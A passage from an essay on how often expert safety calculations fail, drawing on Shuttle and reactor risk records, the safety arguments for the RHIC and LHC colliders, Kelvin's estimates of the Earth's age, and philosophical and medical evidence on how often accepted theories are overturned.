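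According to Hamlin, 25 flights without major changes did little to lower the risk. It fell mainly after the two accidents, when engineers knew what to fix, and by the end it was almost a tenth of what it had been at the start. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) describes a case where the risk rose. NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam because of a workplace-safety directive. More foam then broke off and hit the Shuttle, and the estimated risk went up by about 80%.

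### Reactors

The first full probabilistic risk assessment was the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen. It put the chance of an accident that melts a reactor's core at 1 in 20,000 per year of operation. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study greatly understated its uncertainties, and that nobody could tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low.

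Benjamin and colleagues compare Rasmussen's prediction with what happened. By 2014, commercial reactors worldwide had run for about 15,000 reactor-years and had three core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one accident per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate. If the prediction had been right, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about 4%. The 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,700, so it only just includes Rasmussen's figure. Three reactor cores melted at Fukushima, and counting reactors instead of accidents raises the rate to one in 3,000.

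Benjamin and colleagues also note that two of the accidents happened in the first 4,000 reactor-years, which gives ten times the predicted rate. This figure deserves less weight, because anyone who stops counting soon after an accident will get a high rate.

The fault is most likely in the model. At Three Mile Island, poor control-room instruments misled the operators, a problem the study had left out of its estimate of how often a core would go without emergency cooling. At Chernobyl, the operators took actions that no risk analysis of the time covered. Benjamin and colleagues class only Fukushima as a known kind of risk. Counting only Fukushima gives one accident in 15,000 reactor-years, which is close to the study's 1 in 20,000, so the study may have been about right for the dangers it included. But they classified the accidents afterwards, and they acknowledge that some people would group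 Fukushima with the other two.

One fair defense of the study is that it was about American reactors. Chernobyl was a Soviet design that the United States never used, and Fukushima stood on a coast exposed to large tsunamis. American reactors had run for about 4,000 reactor-years by 2014 with one core melt. At Rasmussen's rate, the chance of at least one melt in that time was 18%, so the American record alone is weak evidence against the study. But if the figure holds only for certain designs and sites, people who live near other reactors can't take reassurance from it.

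### What the famous failures leave out

People remember Bravo and *Challenger* because they went wrong, and few people write about bomb tests whose yields matched the predictions. A list of disasters therefore can't show how often safety calculations fail. Estimating that would require a sample of calculations chosen without knowing how they turned out.

The reactor record comes closest, since it covers every commercial reactor, and rocket launches are the next best source. Cross and Vesely's *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* reports that new rockets have failed on early flights significantly more often than probabilistic risk assessments predicted. The assessments usually describe a mature rocket, after tests and early flights have exposed most of its faults. Applying them to a new rocket is also a model failure, and it affects a whole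 class of calculations.

Benjamin and colleagues tried to measure how much such assessments leave out. They compared the total risk early in a programme with the part that came from dangers engineers already understood:

| System | Early total risk as a multiple of known risk |
|---|---|
| Molniya and Soyuz rockets | about 10 |
| Commercial reactors | 4 to 10 |
| Space Shuttle | about 5 |
| Atlas rocket | about 3 |
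| Delta rocket | about 1 |

The Delta did well because its designers started from the older Thor rocket and replaced the parts that had failed. The Soviet designers of the Molniya and Soyuz rockets worked under extreme time pressure.

The evidence for these multiples is weaker than it looks. For the three rocket families, Benjamin and colleagues measured known risk by the failure rate after the early faults had gone, rather than by an earlier prediction. For the Shuttle, they took the final risk model and removed what NASA had learned from the two accidents. They also looked for programmes with a history of catastrophes or near misses, which would tend to make the multiples too high. But the reactor figure, which doesn't have these problems, is similar. For a complex new system, it seems reasonable to expect the risk to be three to ten times the calculated one.

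Across the rockets and the Shuttle, the chance of losing a vehicle halved after about 40 flights, because engineers fixed each unexpected fault after it appeared. Nobody could learn this way from a disaster that killed everyone, so the multiples from the early flights are the ones that apply to it.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) estimates that commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights. People can trust a rate this low because airlines make about 100,000 flights a day, so the rate comes from counting accidents and doesn't depend on any one engineer's calculation being right.

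The right correction may be to add to the calculated risk rather than multiply it. The reactor study predicted 0.5 core melts per 10,000 reactor-years and the actual rate was 2, so unexpected accidents added 1.5 per 10,000. If a calculation gives one in a billion and leaves out dangers of that size, the true risk is about 1 in 7,000. Multiplying by three to ten would give at most ten in a billion, which is still tiny.

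Benjamin and colleagues prefer the multiple because measures against a known danger often protect against unknown ones too. After *Columbia*, for example, NASA photographed each Shuttle in orbit to look for foam damage, and the photographs would also show damage from tiny meteoroids. Benjamin and colleagues accept that this works only if the measures protect against other dangers as well. A proof that nitrogen can't sustain a chain reaction rules out one way of destroying the world but doesn't protect against any other. The same is true of much of the reasoning in the collider reports. For such arguments, the risk from whatever they missed should be added to the calculated figure, as in Ord and colleagues' formula.

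## The safety arguments for particle colliders

Ord and colleagues tested their formula on two particle colliders. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory near New York, began colliding gold nuclei in 2000. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, started up in 2008 and mostly collides protons. Both machines smash particles together at nearly the speed of light, which packs a lot of energy into a tiny space. People feared this could destroy the Earth in one of three ways.

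One fear was vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, and a violent enough disturbance might tip a small region into a lower one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

Another concern was strange matter. Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, and strange matter would include a third. Some theorists think it could be more stable than ordinary matter. If a small lump of it, called a strangelet, had a negative charge, it would attract and absorb nuclei, growing until it had turned the Earth into a ball about 100 metres in radius.

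The third fear was a black hole. If space has extra dimensions, gravity could be strong enough at short distances for the LHC to make microscopic black holes. Physicists expect these to evaporate at once, but a stable one might slowly consume the Earth.

The main reply to all three is the cosmic-ray argument. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, some with far more energy than any collider can produce, and they have been hitting planets and stars for billions of years. If such collisions were dangerous, we should see the damage. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, cites a 1983 calculation by Piet Hut and Martin Rees that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions had happened close enough to affect us by now. RHIC would add 2 × 10¹¹, so its chance of causing vacuum decay would be at most about 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

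This argument can also cover dangers nobody has thought of, because cosmic-ray collisions test every possible mechanism at once. But the argument works only if those collisions are similar enough to the ones in a collider.

### From supernovae to a limit for RHIC

The comparison with cosmic rays is imperfect for strangelets. When a cosmic ray hits a nucleus on the Moon, the products keep moving at almost the speed of light, and a strangelet moving that fast would probably break up when it hit another nucleus. RHIC's beams collide head-on, so a strangelet could emerge slowly enough to survive. The Moon's survival might therefore not be evidence that RHIC is safe.

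Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, avoided this problem by considering cosmic rays that hit *each other* nearly head-on in space. They estimated how often heavy nuclei collide this way, and found that 10 billion years of collisions would leave about 10⁻⁴¹ p strangelets in each cubic centimetre of the galaxy, where p is the chance that one RHIC collision makes a slow strangelet. Magnetic fields would keep the strangelets near where they formed until the surrounding gas collapsed into a star. A star like the Sun forms from about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres of gas, so it would contain about 10¹⁶ p strangelets.

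A strangelet would consume its star in an explosion like a supernova. In a galaxy of 25 billion stars, this would destroy about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ p stars a year. Galaxies have fewer than five supernovae per thousand years, and Dar and colleagues assumed that astronomers would have noticed if strangelets added half as many again. This gives

2.5 × 10¹⁶ p < 2.5 × 10⁻³, so p < 10⁻¹⁹

With 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, the chance that RHIC makes a dangerous strangelet is below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year.

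If strangelets consumed stars very slowly, the limit would be 100 times weaker. For heavy-ion collisions at the LHC, the limit would be about 53,000 times weaker, or roughly one in 10,000 per year, because cosmic rays with that much energy are rarer. Dar and colleagues acknowledged that the LHC needed a better argument. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the RHIC analysis. Even the 0.3% chance of error given earlier for a calculation of that length is over a million times the calculated limit.

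Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found that the physicists had misdescribed their own results. Dar and colleagues wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But at a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time could be as high as 63%. Jaffe's group wrote in the first version of its review that a limit of one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". The group withdrew the claim after Kent objected, but in April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original version.

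Kent also multiplied the limit for ten years of running, 2 × 10⁻⁸, by the world's six billion people, which gives up to 120 expected deaths. Nobody would have approved an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. This multiplication is a standard way to judge a risk, though De Rújula called it "absurd". The 120 is an upper limit, and Kent stressed that the true risk may be zero. In 2015 Kent corrected a mistake of his own. He had doubled one of the limits he quoted from the other group.

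A more serious problem was the assumption that strangelets last long enough to end up in a star. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, pointed out that a strangelet might decay after, say, a year. One produced in space would then vanish harmlessly, but one produced at RHIC would have time to start consuming the Earth. In that case the supernova record gives no limit. Jaffe and colleagues accepted this in their revised review and relied on theoretical reasons for safety instead. The limit that Dar and colleagues had called "fool-proof" holds only if such short-lived strangelets are extremely unlikely, which they had not shown.

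### Why survival is weak evidence

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, published five years after RHIC started running, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out another gap in the safety arguments. Even if vacuum decay destroyed a typical region of space every 10,000 years, anyone alive would be in a region that had so far survived, so the Earth's survival can't show that such catastrophes are rare.

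This problem matters much less for strangelets and black holes than for vacuum decay. If strangelets or black holes were destroying other planets and stars, we would still be here to see it, so the supernova argument is mostly unaffected. Vacuum decay travels at the speed of light, so nobody could see it happen elsewhere and survive.

Tegmark and Bostrom found a way round this by using the date when the Earth formed. If vacuum decay were common, few regions would last long, so most observers would live on planets that formed early. The chance that a region survives to time t is e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average time before decay. They combined this with an estimate of when habitable planets formed. The Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, and if τ were less than 1.1 billion years, the chance of finding ourselves on a planet that formed so late would be under 0.1%. They concluded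 that natural catastrophes of this kind happen at most about once per billion years. Since Jaffe's group had suggested that natural collisions were at least 1,000 times as likely as colliders to cause one, the risk from colliders would be at most

10⁻⁹ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻¹² per year

This correction also had to be corrected. Kent (2005), in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, argued that the Earth's formation date is evidence only about catastrophes that can strike before a planet exists, such as vacuum decay, and not about asteroid impacts. Tegmark and Bostrom's revised paper uses the date only for vacuum decay. Kent also objected that the factor of 1,000 shrinks to 10 on the most cautious assumptions, which would make the limit 10⁻¹⁰ per year.

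The gap was a serious flaw in the argument about vacuum decay, because our survival can't support a figure as low as 2 × 10⁻³⁶. The corrected limit for RHIC's ten planned years is more than 10²⁴ times higher. The conclusion that RHIC was safe still held because other evidence supported it, much as many theorems are true despite a bad proof. Ord and colleagues overstate the gap by presenting it as a flaw in the whole safety case for RHIC, since the supernova argument hardly depended on our survival.

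Dar's group, Jaffe's group, Tegmark and Bostrom, and Kent all made at least one mistake in analysing these risks. Four analyses are too few to estimate an error rate, and people checked them unusually closely. But they are good evidence that skilled physicists make errors on this subject far more often than once in a billion papers.

### Three layers of argument about black holes

The safety case for the LHC changed several times before the collider opened. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) recounts that physicists said in 1999 that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might. A 2003 CERN report argued that any black holes would evaporate through Hawking radiation, a process nobody has observed. In 2004 a leading theorist questioned whether it happens.

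CERN then commissioned new work, which led to Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. They gave three arguments, each meant to hold even if the previous one failed:

- **Decay.** In quantum mechanics, a heavy object falls apart unless some conservation law prevents it, and no known law protects a microscopic black hole. It should last about 10⁻²⁷ seconds.
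- **Charge.** If black holes are stable after all, many should start with an electric charge, because they form from charged quarks. Those made by cosmic rays would then stop inside the Earth or the Sun, and both have survived for billions of years.
- **Dense stars.** If black holes are stable and also lose their charge, the ones made by cosmic rays would pass straight through the Earth and the Sun, while the LHC might make one slow enough to stay. But white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even the fast ones, and many of these stars are very old.

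The argument from dense stars depends on the distance beyond which gravity behaves in the familiar way. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would need longer than the Sun's remaining lifetime to do the Earth serious harm. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes would already have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can still see. The two ranges overlap, so they cover every possible distance.

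Giddings and Mangano also made cautious assumptions, using the fastest plausible growth for black holes inside the Earth and the slowest for those inside a star. If black holes grow faster than calculated, the Earth is in more danger, but white dwarfs should also be destroyed sooner, which makes their survival stronger evidence of safety.

The arguments from decay and charge rely on related physics, which helps here, though it would usually be a weakness. A black hole would lose its charge through a quantum process similar to the one that makes it evaporate. If physicists are wrong about both processes, black holes would be stable but would also keep their charge, and the survival of the Earth and the Sun would show that they are harmless. Black holes could be dangerous only if they lose their charge but don't evaporate. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which this happens,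 though they couldn't strictly rule it out.

The arguments from charge and dense stars share a more worrying assumption, that cosmic rays make the same black holes as the LHC, and enough of them. A mistake there could weaken both arguments. All three arguments also came from the same two people, one of whom worked at CERN. So it would be wrong to give each argument a 1% chance of failure and multiply these to get one in a million.

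### The 0.15% calculation

Ord and colleagues asked how safe the LHC would have to be if its safety argument were flawed. They took the loss of the Earth to be at least as bad as the deaths of the 6.5 billion people then alive. As an illustration, they set the acceptable limit at 1,000 expected deaths. The part of the risk that comes from a flawed argument then has to satisfy

P(X|¬A) × P(¬A) ≤ 1,000 / (6.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁷

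They supposed that only one in 10,000 arguments this good has a serious flaw, so P(¬A) = 10⁻⁴. Dividing by this gives

P(X|¬A) ≤ 1.5 × 10⁻³, or 0.15%

So even with this generous value for P(¬A), people would have to be confident that the chance of disaster was below 0.15% *if the safety argument was flawed*. Ord and colleagues thought it would be overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument. They concluded that the safety report should not be the final word, not that the LHC was dangerous.

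Such an argument may be available, at least for black holes. Even if the calculations about dense stars were worthless, a disaster would still require extra dimensions within the LHC's reach, black holes that don't evaporate, a way for them to lose their charge, and fast growth inside the Earth. If each of these had a 10% chance given the ones before it, the chance of disaster would be 0.01%, well within the limit. These percentages are invented, and most physicists would choose much lower ones. But the limit depends on how many expected deaths are acceptable. Kent guessed that most people would accept fewer than about ten. Allowing ten would lower the limit to 0.0015%, and 0.01% would then be too high.

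### Replies from physicists and a use in law

Jaffe and colleagues thought the search for worst cases was misguided: "No limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions". They also pointed out that the odd assumptions needed to defeat the cosmic-ray argument don't make RHIC any more likely to produce a dangerous strangelet. Producing one would still require strange matter to be stable in bulk, small lumps to last long enough and be negatively charged, and gold collisions to create them. This is the physicists' best reply, and in the notation of Ord and colleagues, it argues that P(X|¬A) is very low.

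CERN's public statements were less helpful. According to Johnson, its chief scientific officer, Jos Engelen, said officials had instructions to describe the probability of disaster as zero. Engelen compared the risk to the tiny quantum-mechanical chance of a pen falling through a table. Johnson fairly objects that critics had proposed a specific way for the LHC to cause harm, which nobody has done for the pen. The CERN theorist John Ellis replied "We deal in probabilities" when Physics World asked whether physicists should simply say there was no chance of disaster, yet in 2008 he agreed with a colleague that it was wise to avoid the word "probability".

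Mangano once mentioned a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ for the chance that one particular white dwarf would have survived if the LHC could make dangerous black holes. That is strong evidence that the LHC can't make them if the calculation is right, but the figure doesn't include the chance that the calculation is wrong.

Sandberg (2008) showed in *It is hard not to write satire* that allowing for flawed arguments doesn't make every fear worth worrying about. Opponents of the LHC had claimed in court that its liquid-helium coolant might explode. Sandberg counted about seven independent arguments against this, including the long and safe use of liquid helium elsewhere. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that all seven fail is 10⁻²¹, and even with a one in 100 chance each it is 10⁻¹⁴. These figures hold only if the arguments are independent. But even if the arguments shared a weakness,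 the risk would be negligible, because there was so little reason to think the helium could explode.

Johnson, a law professor, applied the same reasoning to courts deciding whether to stop an experiment. Judges usually rely on experts, but nearly all the experts on the LHC had ties to CERN or to people who worked there. Johnson suggested a one in 10 or one in 100 chance that the LHC's safety assessment was wrong. Those rates are too high for this purpose. The one in 10 comes from the study of statistical results in *Nature* and the *BMJ*, where nearly all the errors were too small to change whether a result was significant.

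The LHC's own construction provides more relevant evidence. One of its magnets failed in a test in 2007 because the designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces, and four engineering reviews had missed the mistake. Johnson advises judges to look at who wrote the safety case, what those people stood to gain, and how many judgement calls the argument required. This advice doesn't depend on any particular error rate.

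### What years of running the colliders can show

The colliders have now run for many years without destroying the Earth, but this is only weak evidence that they are safe. Twenty years without a disaster would rule out, with 95% confidence, only risks above about 14% per year, and the safety debate was about risks millions of times smaller. Tegmark and Bostrom's point also applies, since nobody would be around to record a failure.

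Some of the feared disasters would also be slow. Johnson notes that, on Giddings and Mangano's analysis, a stable black hole might take 300,000 years to consume the Earth if there were one extra dimension, so a collider could have made one in 2010 without anyone having noticed yet.

The measurements from the colliders are more useful than the fact that we survived them. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) explained that the case against strangelets relies on a model in which heavy-ion collisions are too hot for such fragile lumps of matter to form. About 1,000 collisions at the LHC would be enough for a first test of that model. Detectors could also recognise an evaporating black hole by its burst of particles, which would confirm the argument that black holes would decay. The absence of such bursts would suggest that the LHC isn't making black holes that evaporate, but it would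 be much weaker evidence against stable ones, which would produce no burst.

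## How often scientific consensus is overturned

The physicists who assessed the colliders could check each other's steps, but they all relied on the same background physics. If that physics had been wrong in some relevant way, their conclusion could have been false even if every step was valid. Referees and proof checkers rarely catch this kind of error because they also take the accepted theory for granted. Ord and colleagues use a separate term, P(T), for the probability that the theory is adequate. To estimate it, people have looked at how often scientists abandon theories they once accepted.

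### Kelvin's two calculations

Lord Kelvin's age of the Earth is the standard example, though the usual account of his mistake is wrong. Kelvin assumed that the Earth began as a uniformly hot ball of rock and has been cooling from the surface ever since. As the cooled outer layer thickens, the temperature rises less steeply with depth, so the steepness today gives the age. If heat moves only by conduction, the formula is

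t = T² / (πκG²)

where T is the difference between the starting temperature and the surface temperature, G is the rise in temperature per unit of depth, and κ measures how fast heat spreads through rock.

Kelvin took T from experiments on melting rock (3,900°C), G from measurements in the ground (about 36°C per kilometre) and κ from laboratory tests (about 1.2 square millimetres per second). These values give roughly 100 million years. His full range was 24 to 400 million years (England, Molnar and Richter, American Scientist, 2007), which is wide partly because G varies from place to place and the formula squares it. His last estimate, in 1899, was 24 million years (Davies, *Thermal Evolution of the Mantle*, 2007), but the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old.

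The American Scientist article shows that including heat from radioactive decay would hardly have changed Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age, although Ord and colleagues repeat the popular explanation that he was wrong because he didn't know about it. Radioactive decay produces about half as much heat as the Earth now loses, but that heat is spread throughout a mantle 2,900 kilometres thick. In 100 million years, conduction can bring up heat from only the outer 100 kilometres, about 5% of the mantle's volume. Even with radioactive heat included, Kelvin's method can't give an age much above 100 million years.

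Kelvin's larger mistake was to assume that heat inside the Earth moves only by conduction. Over millions of years the solid mantle flows and carries heat up from great depths, which keeps the temperature gradient near the surface steep. Osmond Fisher, a clergyman, made this objection in 1881. In 1895 Kelvin's former assistant John Perry calculated that if a solid lid 50 kilometres thick covered a churning interior, the measured gradient would fit any age up to 2 or 3 billion years. Kelvin was not persuaded, because the tides showed that the Earth was as rigid as steel. But a demonstration he was fond of, in which bullets sank through shoemaker's wax over a year, shows that a material can be hard in the short run and fluid in the long run.

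Stevenson (2010), in *A broader picture of Rutherford's geophysicists*, agrees that Kelvin's main error was in his treatment of heat flow. He adds that Kelvin could have got about 10 billion years by dividing the Earth's total heat by the rate at which it loses heat. Davies credits radioactivity with settling the controversy, but accepts that it did not answer Kelvin's reasoning about conduction. Radioactivity mattered most because it gave geologists a way to date rocks. In the calculation itself, heat flow was clearly the larger omission. That was a failure of Kelvin's model, since physicists still accept the laws of heat he used.

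Kelvin's other calculation, of the Sun's age, was wrong because the theory behind it was wrong. He worked out how much energy the Sun could have gained from gravity as it formed, and concluded that it could have shone at its present rate for no more than 100 million years. Nobody in the 1860s could have found the mistake by checking his work, because the Sun runs on nuclear fusion, which physicists recognised as its power source only in the 1930s. Stacey (2000), in *Kelvin's age of the Earth paradox revisited*, argues that Kelvin's estimate for the Earth rested on shaky assumptions and would have carried little weight if it had not matched his estimate for the Sun.

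Kelvin therefore had two arguments, based on different evidence, that agreed but were both wrong by a factor of ten or more. The errors had different causes, so the agreement was a coincidence, but it must have looked like strong confirmation. In 1904 the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that Kelvin had limited the Earth's age provided nobody discovered a new source of heat. Kelvin's limit for the Sun was about right if that condition held. Estimating the actual age also required the probability that the condition was false.

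### The pessimistic meta-induction

Some philosophers have argued that the condition is nearly always false. Their target is *scientific realism*, the view that successful theories are at least approximately true and that the unseen things they describe, such as electrons, exist. In 1978 Hilary Putnam, a defender of realism at the time, described a "disastrous" inference that threatened it. If no theoretical term from the science of more than fifty years ago referred to anything real, the terms scientists use now probably don't either. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, supplied the historical cases. Philosophers call the resulting argument the *pessimistic meta-induction*, and it goes roughly like this:

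1. Many past theories were successful, in that they explained a lot and made correct predictions.
2. Most of those theories were false, and the main things they described do not exist.
3. Present theories are no more likely to be true, given their success, than past ones were.
4. Therefore most successful present theories are probably false.

Laudan guessed that for every successful past theory whose central terms refer to something real, one could find half a dozen whose terms don't. That would make 86% of successful past theories false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* explains that philosophers disagree about whether Laudan meant to generalise about successful theories. He may only have wanted to show that success doesn't guarantee truth. One good example is enough to show that, but not to estimate how often successful theories are false.

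The philosopher Kyle Stanford proposed a different version in 2006, which concerns scientists' imagination:

1. Scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory when the evidence supported some alternative equally well, because nobody had thought of the alternative.
2. Later scientists thought of it and adopted it.
3. Present scientists are no better at thinking of every alternative.
4. Therefore present theories probably have unconceived rivals too.

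When Kelvin worked on the Sun, he could compare only the energy sources he knew about. A report that lists the ways a disaster could happen and rules them out one at a time may likewise miss those nobody has thought of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this newer argument, about unconceived possibilities, still needs the older one, about past theories that proved wrong. If later theories keep most of what earlier theories got right, the rivals nobody has thought of may not be very different from what scientists already believe.

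### Laudan's examples

Laudan listed twelve theories he considered successful but false. They include the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the four humours of medicine, phlogiston (a substance supposedly released by burning), caloric (a fluid supposed to be heat) and the ether (a medium supposed to carry light).

The theory of the four humours does not seem successful in the way that modern chemistry is. Realists therefore often restrict their claim to "mature" sciences, which would remove much of the list. Laudan replied that realists tend to define a mature science as one whose new theories preserve the old ones, which makes the claim true by definition. Such a restriction also cannot easily exclude one of his examples, the ether, which belonged to mathematical physics. A theory based on the ether predicted that a bright spot would appear in the middle of a round object's shadow,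 and experimenters found it. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell thought that the ether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in science.

Later authors have collected stronger cases. A list by Peter Vickers includes Niels Bohr's prediction of the colours of light that ionised helium emits. The prediction was correct, although electrons do not orbit nuclei as Bohr imagined. So premise 1 still holds, but far fewer theories support it than Laudan claimed.

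However, none of these lists can show what percentage of successful theories failed, because their compilers looked for the ones that did. Laudan introduced his six-to-one ratio with "I daresay", and he did not count the successful theories that scientists have kept.

### Whether the inference ignores a base rate

Lewis (2001), in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, argues that the inference would fail even if Laudan's history were right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his point with numbers. Suppose that only one past theory in 50 was true, that true theories always succeed, and that 5% of false theories succeed by luck. Out of 1,000 theories, there would be:

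| | Successful | Unsuccessful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| False | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 69 | 931 | 1,000 |

Of the 69 successful theories, 49 (71%) are false. Success is still a good test here, because it raises the chance that a theory is true from 2% to 29%. Most of the successful theories are false only because so few theories were true to begin with. If half of today's 1,000 theories were true, the same test would pass 500 true theories and 25 false ones, so 95% of the successful ones would be true.

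Magnus and Callender (2004) argue in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy* that realists commit this fallacy too. The main argument for realism is that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't roughly true, but this leaves out what share of the theories scientists considered were true to begin with. They doubt that anyone can find out, since there is no neutral way to count theories. They conclude that people should argue about particular things, such as atoms or neutrinos, on the evidence for each.

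Realists have answered that their argument doesn't need the missing base rate. *The 'No Miracles Argument' Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) points out that realists defend only well-established theories, not current theories in general. Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, objects that the charge treats a theory as if it were drawn at random from a population. Dyck (2023), in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, rejects an earlier defence of the realists and sees little hope for any version that relies only on probabilities. Philosophers were still debating the charge in 2025.

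The fallacy matters less for estimating P(T) than this literature suggests. The 71% already describes successful theories, so it can be used directly to estimate how often they are false, whether success was a poor test of truth or true theories were rare. But Lewis, Magnus and Callender do show that a past rate applies to the present only if today's candidate theories are no better than past ones, so the estimate depends on premise 3.

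### Whether present theories are different

*How the growth of science ends theory change* (Fahrbach 2011) gives a reason to reject premise 3. The number of scientific papers has doubled every 15 to 20 years for three centuries, so at least 80% of all scientific work is fairly recent. The theories on the pessimists' lists come from roughly the first 5% of that work. Fahrbach argued that scientists have overturned hardly any highly successful theories in the last 50 to 80 years, when they did most of their work.

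Brad Wray replied in 2013 that a scientist in 1890 or 1950 could have said the same. If output doubles every 20 years, the latest 60 years always contain 87.5% of all the work ever done, so a physicist in 1890 could have used that figure to defend the ether. Florian Müller added in 2015 that more papers need not mean better-tested theories, because basic results come quickly and later progress takes much more work.

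Wray's reply defeats the argument from growth, but it doesn't account for the lack of recent failures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also objects that Wray treats every period as equally far from the truth. On that assumption, Einstein's theory of gravity would be as likely to be overturned as Aristotle's crystalline spheres were, which is hard to believe given how many precise tests Einstein's theory has passed.

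Still, the recent record looks better than it is, for two reasons. First, overturning a theory often takes a long time. Newton's mechanics lasted more than 200 years, so a theory from 1990 has had little time to be overturned. Second, a list of today's best theories leaves out the ones that have already been overturned. A fair count would start from the textbooks of 1950. It would include at least one large failure, because most geologists then believed that continents don't move, and changed their minds only in the 1960s.

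If someone checked 100 leading theories and found that none had been overturned, the usual 95% upper limit on the failure rate would still be about 3%. There are too few major theories for such a count to establish a rate much below 1%.

### What "overturned" means

Premise 2 is that most successful past theories were false. Scientists still use many of those theories, however. The philosopher Timothy Lyons lists false theories that made successful predictions, including Newton's mechanics and Mendeleev's periodic law. Newton's theory explains 531 of the 574 arcseconds (3,600ths of a degree) by which Mercury's orbit turns each century, and Einstein's explains the other 43.

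The mathematician Henri Poincaré pointed out in 1900 that equations can survive when the theory behind them is replaced. The physicist Augustin Fresnel had derived equations for how much light a surface reflects by assuming an ether. When Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism replaced Fresnel's, the equations stayed the same and only the account of what was vibrating changed. *Structural realists* conclude that people should believe only a theory's mathematical structure. According to the Encyclopedia of Philosophy and the Social Sciences (2012), the survival of such structure also gives us reason to expect that later scientists will regard our own theories as approximately true.

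Laudan was not persuaded, because physicists had also made claims about the ether's density and how it interacts with matter, and none of these could survive in a theory that has no ether. Kyle Stanford adds that people identify the good parts of an old theory by looking at which parts are still accepted, so the good parts always seem to survive. His objection is serious for anyone assessing a risk, who needs to know in advance which parts of a theory to rely on.

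However, a risk estimate needs only an adequate theory, and a claim can be adequate for one question but not for another. Laudan mentions that chemists of the late 19th century assumed that matter is never created or destroyed. When hydrogen burns, the products weigh less than the ingredients by about two parts in ten billion, which was too little for those chemists to detect. When hydrogen fuses into helium, the loss is 0.7%, and the energy released keeps the Sun shining. The assumption therefore caused no noticeable error in the laboratory, but it made Kelvin's estimate of the Sun's age far too low.

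The rate at which scientists replace theories overstates the chance that a theory will fail in familiar conditions. But the survival of old equations is only weak evidence that calculations using them will be right in unfamiliar conditions. The laws of heat and gravity that Kelvin used are still good approximations, but his estimate of the Sun's age was wrong because they didn't cover nuclear fusion, which powers the Sun.

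### Attempts to count

Moti Mizrahi tried to use random samples instead of hand-picked examples. For a 2013 paper, he collected 124 instances of the word "theory" from various sources and drew 40 at random. Scientists still accepted 72% of the sampled theories, had abandoned 15% and were debating 12%. In a 2016 paper, he again found that random samples did not contain significantly more abandoned theories and entities than accepted ones.

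This improves on Laudan's list, but 15% is only six theories, and the usual 95% interval runs from about 6% to 30%. Authors probably also write more about theories that people still use, which would make the abandoned share too low. Some of the accepted theories will presumably be abandoned later. Magnus and Callender had already raised a more basic problem. They compared sampling past theories to pouring half the balls from one urn into another and then drawing only from the second. Even random draws from the second urn are representative of the first only if both urns contain the same mixture.

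In *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022), Vickers suggests looking at individual claims instead of whole theories. He argues that a claim is safe if at least 95% of the relevant scientists regard it as an established fact and they form a large, diverse, international community. He maintains that no claim that met this standard has been overturned. Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age would not have met it. *John Perry's neglected critique of Kelvin's age for the Earth* records that geologists opposed him almost unanimously, and *The Age of the Earth in the Twentieth Century* (2007) describes how the geologist Thomas Chamberlin questioned whether the Earth had started out molten.

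The obvious test of Vickers's rule is the ether, which most physicists accepted in 1880. He can answer that those physicists were too few and too alike to count as a large and diverse community. That may well be right, but it resembles the kind of reply Laudan complained about, since a strict enough standard will exclude any awkward case. The rule is probably a good guide to what to believe, but its perfect record rests on few cases, because large international scientific communities are mostly a product of the last century.

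### Reversals in medicine

Medicine has much better data, because doctors adopt many treatments before trials have properly tested them. A *medical reversal* happens when a new and better study finds that an established practice doesn't work, or works no better than a cheaper or older one.

*A Decade of Reversal* (Prasad et al., 2013) reviewed the 363 articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2001 to 2010 that tested an established medical practice. Of these, 146 (40%) reversed the practice, 138 (38%) supported it and 79 (22%) were inconclusive. One reversed practice was routinely putting stents, small tubes that hold an artery open, into patients with stable heart disease. The stents widened the arteries, but a 2007 trial found that adding them to drug treatment did not prevent deaths or heart attacks.

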